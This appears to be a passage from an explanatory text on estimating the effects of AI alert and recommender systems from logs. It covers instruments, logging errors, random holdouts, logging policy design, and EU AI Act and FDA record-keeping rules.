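An instrument can be used to estimate the effect without the missing input. In the hospital with two wards, adjusting for the ward made the bias worse, but the ward setting can serve as an instrument. One ward has an alert rate of 85% and a death rate of 15.75%, and the other has an alert rate of 15% and a death rate of 19.25%. Dividing the difference in deaths by the difference in alerts gives −3.5/70 = −0.05, the true effect. If the benefit varied between patients, this ratio might not equal the average effect.

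In *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) derive bounds from both an instrument and a limit on Λ. They apply the method to the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment to study whether Medicaid coverage changes how often people use emergency departments. Together, the two assumptions have testable consequences, so the data can sometimes show that the instrument and the chosen Λ cannot both be right.

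## What logs must record for the estimate to stand

Analysts turn to sensitivity analysis when a log lacks information that the AI system had when it made its recommendation. Saving that information at the time is much easier than reconstructing it later.

### What current logs contain

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, lists inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors as the typical contents of logs, but not the probability of each output. Aronow and colleagues describe the same gap in recommender systems, where analysts often know the inputs but companies generally do not record how the system turned them into probabilities.

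An analyst can sometimes work out a missing probability if the system's mechanism is known. Mosaffa and Rafieian (2026), in *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization*, used data from a platform that showed about 1.6 billion advertisements on phones over 30 days in 2015. They list 14 fields, including the time, device, app, advertisement, bid, location and click, but none gives the probability that the advertisement would appear. However, the platform chose advertisements by a weighted lottery, in which doubling an advertisement's bid multiplied by its quality score made it twice as likely to appear relative to another. The quality scores were the same for every user, so no unrecorded fact about a user could affect the choice. This method doesn't work for an alert with a fixed threshold, because it involves no lottery.

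### How inputs go missing

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe several ways that logs go wrong. They built Microsoft's Decision Service, which chooses actions partly at random and learns from the results. It has been used to pick news stories for the MSN homepage. In their experience, a log may store a reference to a database entry instead of the value. If another process then updates the entry, the analyst later reads a value that the system never received.

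A hospital log can fail in the same way if a laboratory corrects a result or a physician adds to a note after an alert. The revised note may describe how the patient responded to treatment. An analyst who adjusts for the note would then be adjusting for a consequence of the alert.

Images and free text are especially easy to lose. They are large and often stored in separate systems, so the log may hold only a link. If the archive later deletes or replaces the file, the link no longer leads to the original input.

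Vendors may also keep a model's inputs secret and give the hospital only a score. Even when a partner cooperates, its numbers can be hard to reproduce. Agarwal and colleagues needed several weeks to reproduce the click statistics that one customer used, partly because the customer's method had changed and the details arrived at different times.

Privacy is a good reason to delete some data. Mosaffa and Rafieian point out that a few location points can identify a person. They also found that location added little to ad targeting once a user had seen more than about 25 ads, and they recommend using it selectively. The log is still complete if a company stops feeding location into its system, but if the system uses location and the company then deletes it, location becomes an unrecorded input.

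A model update can create a gap in the log if the new version reads a field that the log was not designed to hold. If the log also does not identify the model version, the analyst can't tell which cases are affected.

### What logging errors cost

Agarwal and colleagues measured the damage from errors they had seen in practice. They took a day of data from MSN, where the probability of each choice was known, and introduced one error at a time into a randomly chosen 80% of it. They used the faulty data to learn a rule for choosing articles and estimated the rule's performance, first on the same data and then on the remaining 20%. With correct data, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other.

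| Error in the log | Factor by which the estimates differed |
|---|---|
| Editors override 10% of choices, but the log keeps the original probabilities | 3.0 |
| The log lists the chosen action among the inputs | 8.7 |
| Default values replace the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| Users' demographic details are missing | 2.4 |
| Clicks on the two most popular articles arrive early | 1.3 |

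The largest error came from a field that reveals the decision. A model can learn that the marked article is the one that gets clicks, but the mark does not exist when the system chooses an article. A hospital log would have a similar problem if an analyst treated the time a nurse acknowledged an alert as a recorded covariate.

A hospital estimating the effect of one alert would probably see smaller factors than these. Agarwal and colleagues searched the faulty data for the best rule, which favours rules that look good because of the errors. MSN also had dozens of articles to choose from, while an alert either appears or does not.

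The missing and altered inputs caused problems even though the logged probabilities were correct. Those probabilities protect the estimate of what the deployed system achieved, as the earlier derivation showed. But to estimate how a different rule would have performed, the analyst must know what that rule would have done in each case, which depends on the inputs at the time.

To prevent the error in the last row, the Decision Service waits the same amount of time for every outcome. On MSN it waits ten minutes, and a story with no click by then counts as not clicked. A hospital could record whether each patient, with or without an alert, died within 30 days of their first qualifying score.

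### The minimum record

The Decision Service writes down the inputs, the action and its probability at the moment of decision, and adds the outcome later. An alert system needs a somewhat longer record, because people act between the software's decision and the outcome:

| Item | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Copy of the inputs at that moment | Adjusting for them, and evaluating other rules |
| Risk score | Adjusting for everything the model used, if the alert depends only on the score |
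| Threshold in force | Comparing patients just above and just below it |
| Model version | Separating cases that different rules decided, and rerunning the right model |
| Probability of an alert, and the result of the random draw | Weighting cases without access to the inputs |
| Whether and when the alert appeared on screen | Distinguishing an alert that the software sent from one that somebody saw |
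| What the clinician did next | Studying how the alert changed care |

The log needs such a row for every patient the system scores, including those who never qualify for an alert. A log of alerts alone has no comparison group. The German mammography study could adjust for the AI's prediction because the software stored one for every examination.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of system events are not enough, because many failures come from how people delegate to an AI system, oversee it and correct its mistakes. An analyst can estimate an alert's effect without the clinician's later actions, and should not adjust for them. But if the alert has no effect, those actions can help show whether clinicians ignored it or followed it without benefit.

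If privacy or storage limits what a hospital can keep, the probability and the result of the draw are the most valuable items for estimating the deployed rule's effect. These two fields can replace a page of notes for that purpose, but they don't help evaluate a new rule that would read those notes.

The Decision Service also seeds its random-number generator with each case's identifier and records which model made the decision, so engineers can reproduce the decision exactly.

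### Withholding some alerts at random

A random holdout creates the overlap that a fixed threshold lacks. The system withholds the alert from a random share of the patients who qualify, and records that it did so. These patients met the same threshold as those who had alerts, so their death rate estimates what the alerted patients' rate would have been without an alert, and the comparison needs no inputs or models.

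The cost depends on how well the alert works. Suppose that 10% of qualifying patients die without an alert and 8% die with one. For 10,000 qualifying patients, the expected results are:

| Share withheld | Patients without an alert | Extra deaths | Margin of error for the effect (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 10 | ±2.7 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 20 | ±1.9 points |
| 20% | 2,000 | 40 | ±1.4 points |
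| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | ±1.1 points |

A small holdout risks fewer lives but takes longer to produce a precise estimate. If one visit in ten qualifies, a 10% holdout still has a margin of error almost as large as the effect after 100,000 visits. Several hospitals could pool their data. They could also measure something that changes more often than mortality, such as the time to antibiotics, although faster treatment would not prove that the alert saves lives.

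Withholding a warning that a hospital believes will help can be ethically justified while its benefit is uncertain. The extra deaths in the table occur only if the alert works, which is what the hospital is trying to find out. If the alert does nothing, withholding it does no harm, and if it distracts staff from better judgements, patients do better without it. The justification weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates, so the hospital should decide beforehand what result would end the holdout.

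A hospital could also limit the holdout to patients who score just above the alert threshold. Withholding alerts from these patients is easier to justify because the hospital already gives none to patients with slightly lower scores. The estimate would not cover the sickest patients, for whom withholding alerts is hardest to defend.

Staff should know that the holdout exists. Otherwise, a withheld alert could falsely reassure them, which could harm the patient and make the alert look more useful than it is.

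The software should make one random draw per visit to decide whether to withhold the alert. COMPOSER recalculates its score every hour. If a system like it made a new draw each time, with a 10% chance of withholding the alert, only one patient in 1,000 would still be without an alert after three hours above the threshold. Seeding the random-number generator with the visit number, much as the Decision Service does with its cases, would give the same result every hour.

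### Choosing the probabilities in advance

A holdout is a simple logging policy, which is the rule that determines how often the system takes each action while it gathers data. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which probabilities give the most accurate weighted estimate of another rule's value. The answer depends on what the designer knows:

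- If the designer knows nothing about the future rule or the likely outcomes, equal probabilities minimise the worst-case error.
- If the designer knows both, each action's probability should be proportional to the chance that the new rule would take it, multiplied by the square root of its success rate.
- If the designer has several candidate rules in mind, the policy should aim at a blend of them, based on the squares of their probabilities.

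When there are many actions, the choice of policy for collecting records can greatly affect how many are needed. In one simulation, a system could recommend any of 10,000 items, and the new rule chose among the best ten. The researchers compared a policy that picked at random from all the items with one that picked from the ten that looked best in noisy predictions. The second policy needed 1,000 records to match the accuracy of 100,000 from the first. Noisy predictions also add error, and Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling them towards their average before using them to set the probabilities.

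An alert has only two actions, so a hospital cannot expect gains of that size. Under their formula, a hospital collecting a log only to evaluate "never show an alert" would never show one. That log would be useless for comparing alerts with no alerts. An even split is close to the most precise design for that comparison in the table above. The formula also minimises only statistical error and does not limit the harm done while gathering the data.

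It still helps to choose the questions before logging begins. If a hospital might later lower its threshold from 65 to 60, it should show alerts for a random share of patients who score between 60 and 65. Withholding alerts for patients who score above 65 would provide no information about patients in that range.

### When something overrides the draw

In *Enough?*, Dimmery and Munger (2025) respond to Aronow and colleagues' argument that known probabilities make randomised trials special. They agree that companies should record and share these probabilities, but doubt that the probabilities are sufficient. One reason is that many systems have a second stage, in which engineers' rules decide whether the model's proposed action is safe, so the probability that the model proposes an action is not the probability that the system takes it.

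Recording the final probability of an alert solves this if the software applies all the later rules. If a rule blocks alerts for patients already in intensive care, their final probability is 0. This doesn't harm an estimate of the deployed rule's value, because the deployed rule changes nothing for these patients. A rule that forces an alert is worse, because it sets the final probability to 1 and leaves no comparable patients without an alert.

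A person in the chain makes the final probability unknowable. Return to the hospital where the software proposes an alert with probability 0.8 for patients with the danger sign and 0.2 for the others. Now suppose the alert appears only if a nurse opens the chart, which happens for 90% of proposed alerts when the sign is present and 40% when it is absent. In 1,000 visits, 400 patients have an alert on screen and 180 die. Without any alerts, 200 would die. Weighting by different probabilities gives these estimates of that number:

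| Treatment | Probability of an alert used in the weights | Estimated deaths without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on screen | Software's probability, 0.8 or 0.2 | 267.5 |
| Alert on screen | Final probability, 0.72 or 0.08 | 200 |
| Alert proposed | Software's probability, 0.8 or 0.2 | 200 |

The estimate in the first row is that the alerts prevent 87.5 deaths, when they prevent 20, so Dimmery and Munger are right to worry. The second row is correct, but it requires a nurse's probability of opening a chart, which no log can record. In the third, the analyst treats the software's proposal as the treatment and counts everything the nurse does afterwards as part of its effect. This gives the value of the deployed rule without any information about the nurse, as long as the log records the proposal separately from the display.

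Dimmery and Munger add that estimating the effect of the final action requires using the proposal as an instrument, which needs strict assumptions and may give an effect for an unrepresentative group. The assumptions are milder here. If a proposal that nobody sees has no effect, all 20 prevented deaths are among the 400 patients with an alert on screen, so the alert lowered their death rate by 5 percentage points. Alerts appear only when there is a proposal, so this group includes every patient who had an alert.

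Their other objection is that people outside the company could not interpret the probabilities. They imagine receiving a list of a million user identifiers with a 20% probability of "XUserThreshold03" and an 80% probability of "XUserThreshold10". The probabilities would be complete, but an outsider would not know what the treatments were or who the users were. The company has to define each treatment, explain its fields and give researchers access, because better logging of the final action does not solve this problem. Dimmery, who used to work at Meta, and Munger note that the people best placed to benefit from known probabilities work for a few large technology firms.

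They also point out that an estimate describes one group of people, one version of the treatment, one place and one time. A hospital with perfect records from last year still has to judge whether those records apply to this year's patients and software.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor it in use. The article specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a database. Those logs must include the input data behind each match, but they need not include the inputs that produced no match, which an evaluation would need for comparison.

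Article 12 does not explicitly require the logs of other high-risk systems to contain inputs, and it does not mention probabilities for any system. The appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them in July 2026:

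| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, which include medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

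Once the duties apply, developers and users of these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the rule for organisations that use the systems. Six months is long enough to count deaths within 30 days, but too short to count cancers that appear two years after a mammogram. Both articles require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so developers and users may have to keep some logs longer.

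Duties for medical devices may become weaker. The July amendment allows the European Commission to limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, for products whose own safety laws give equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The amendment does not let it limit Article 26.

A separate reform, not yet law, would go further: Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that it would remove medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission reintroduced specific ones. The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the original proposal. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations,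 warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These reports cover only incidents, so they lack the uneventful cases needed for a comparison. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices plan how to monitor performance after release, but draft guidance is not binding. Neither the reporting rule nor the guidance requires anyone to keep the inputs or the probability behind every recommendation. A hospital that wants these records should require them in its contract with the vendor, along with the right to use them for evaluation.
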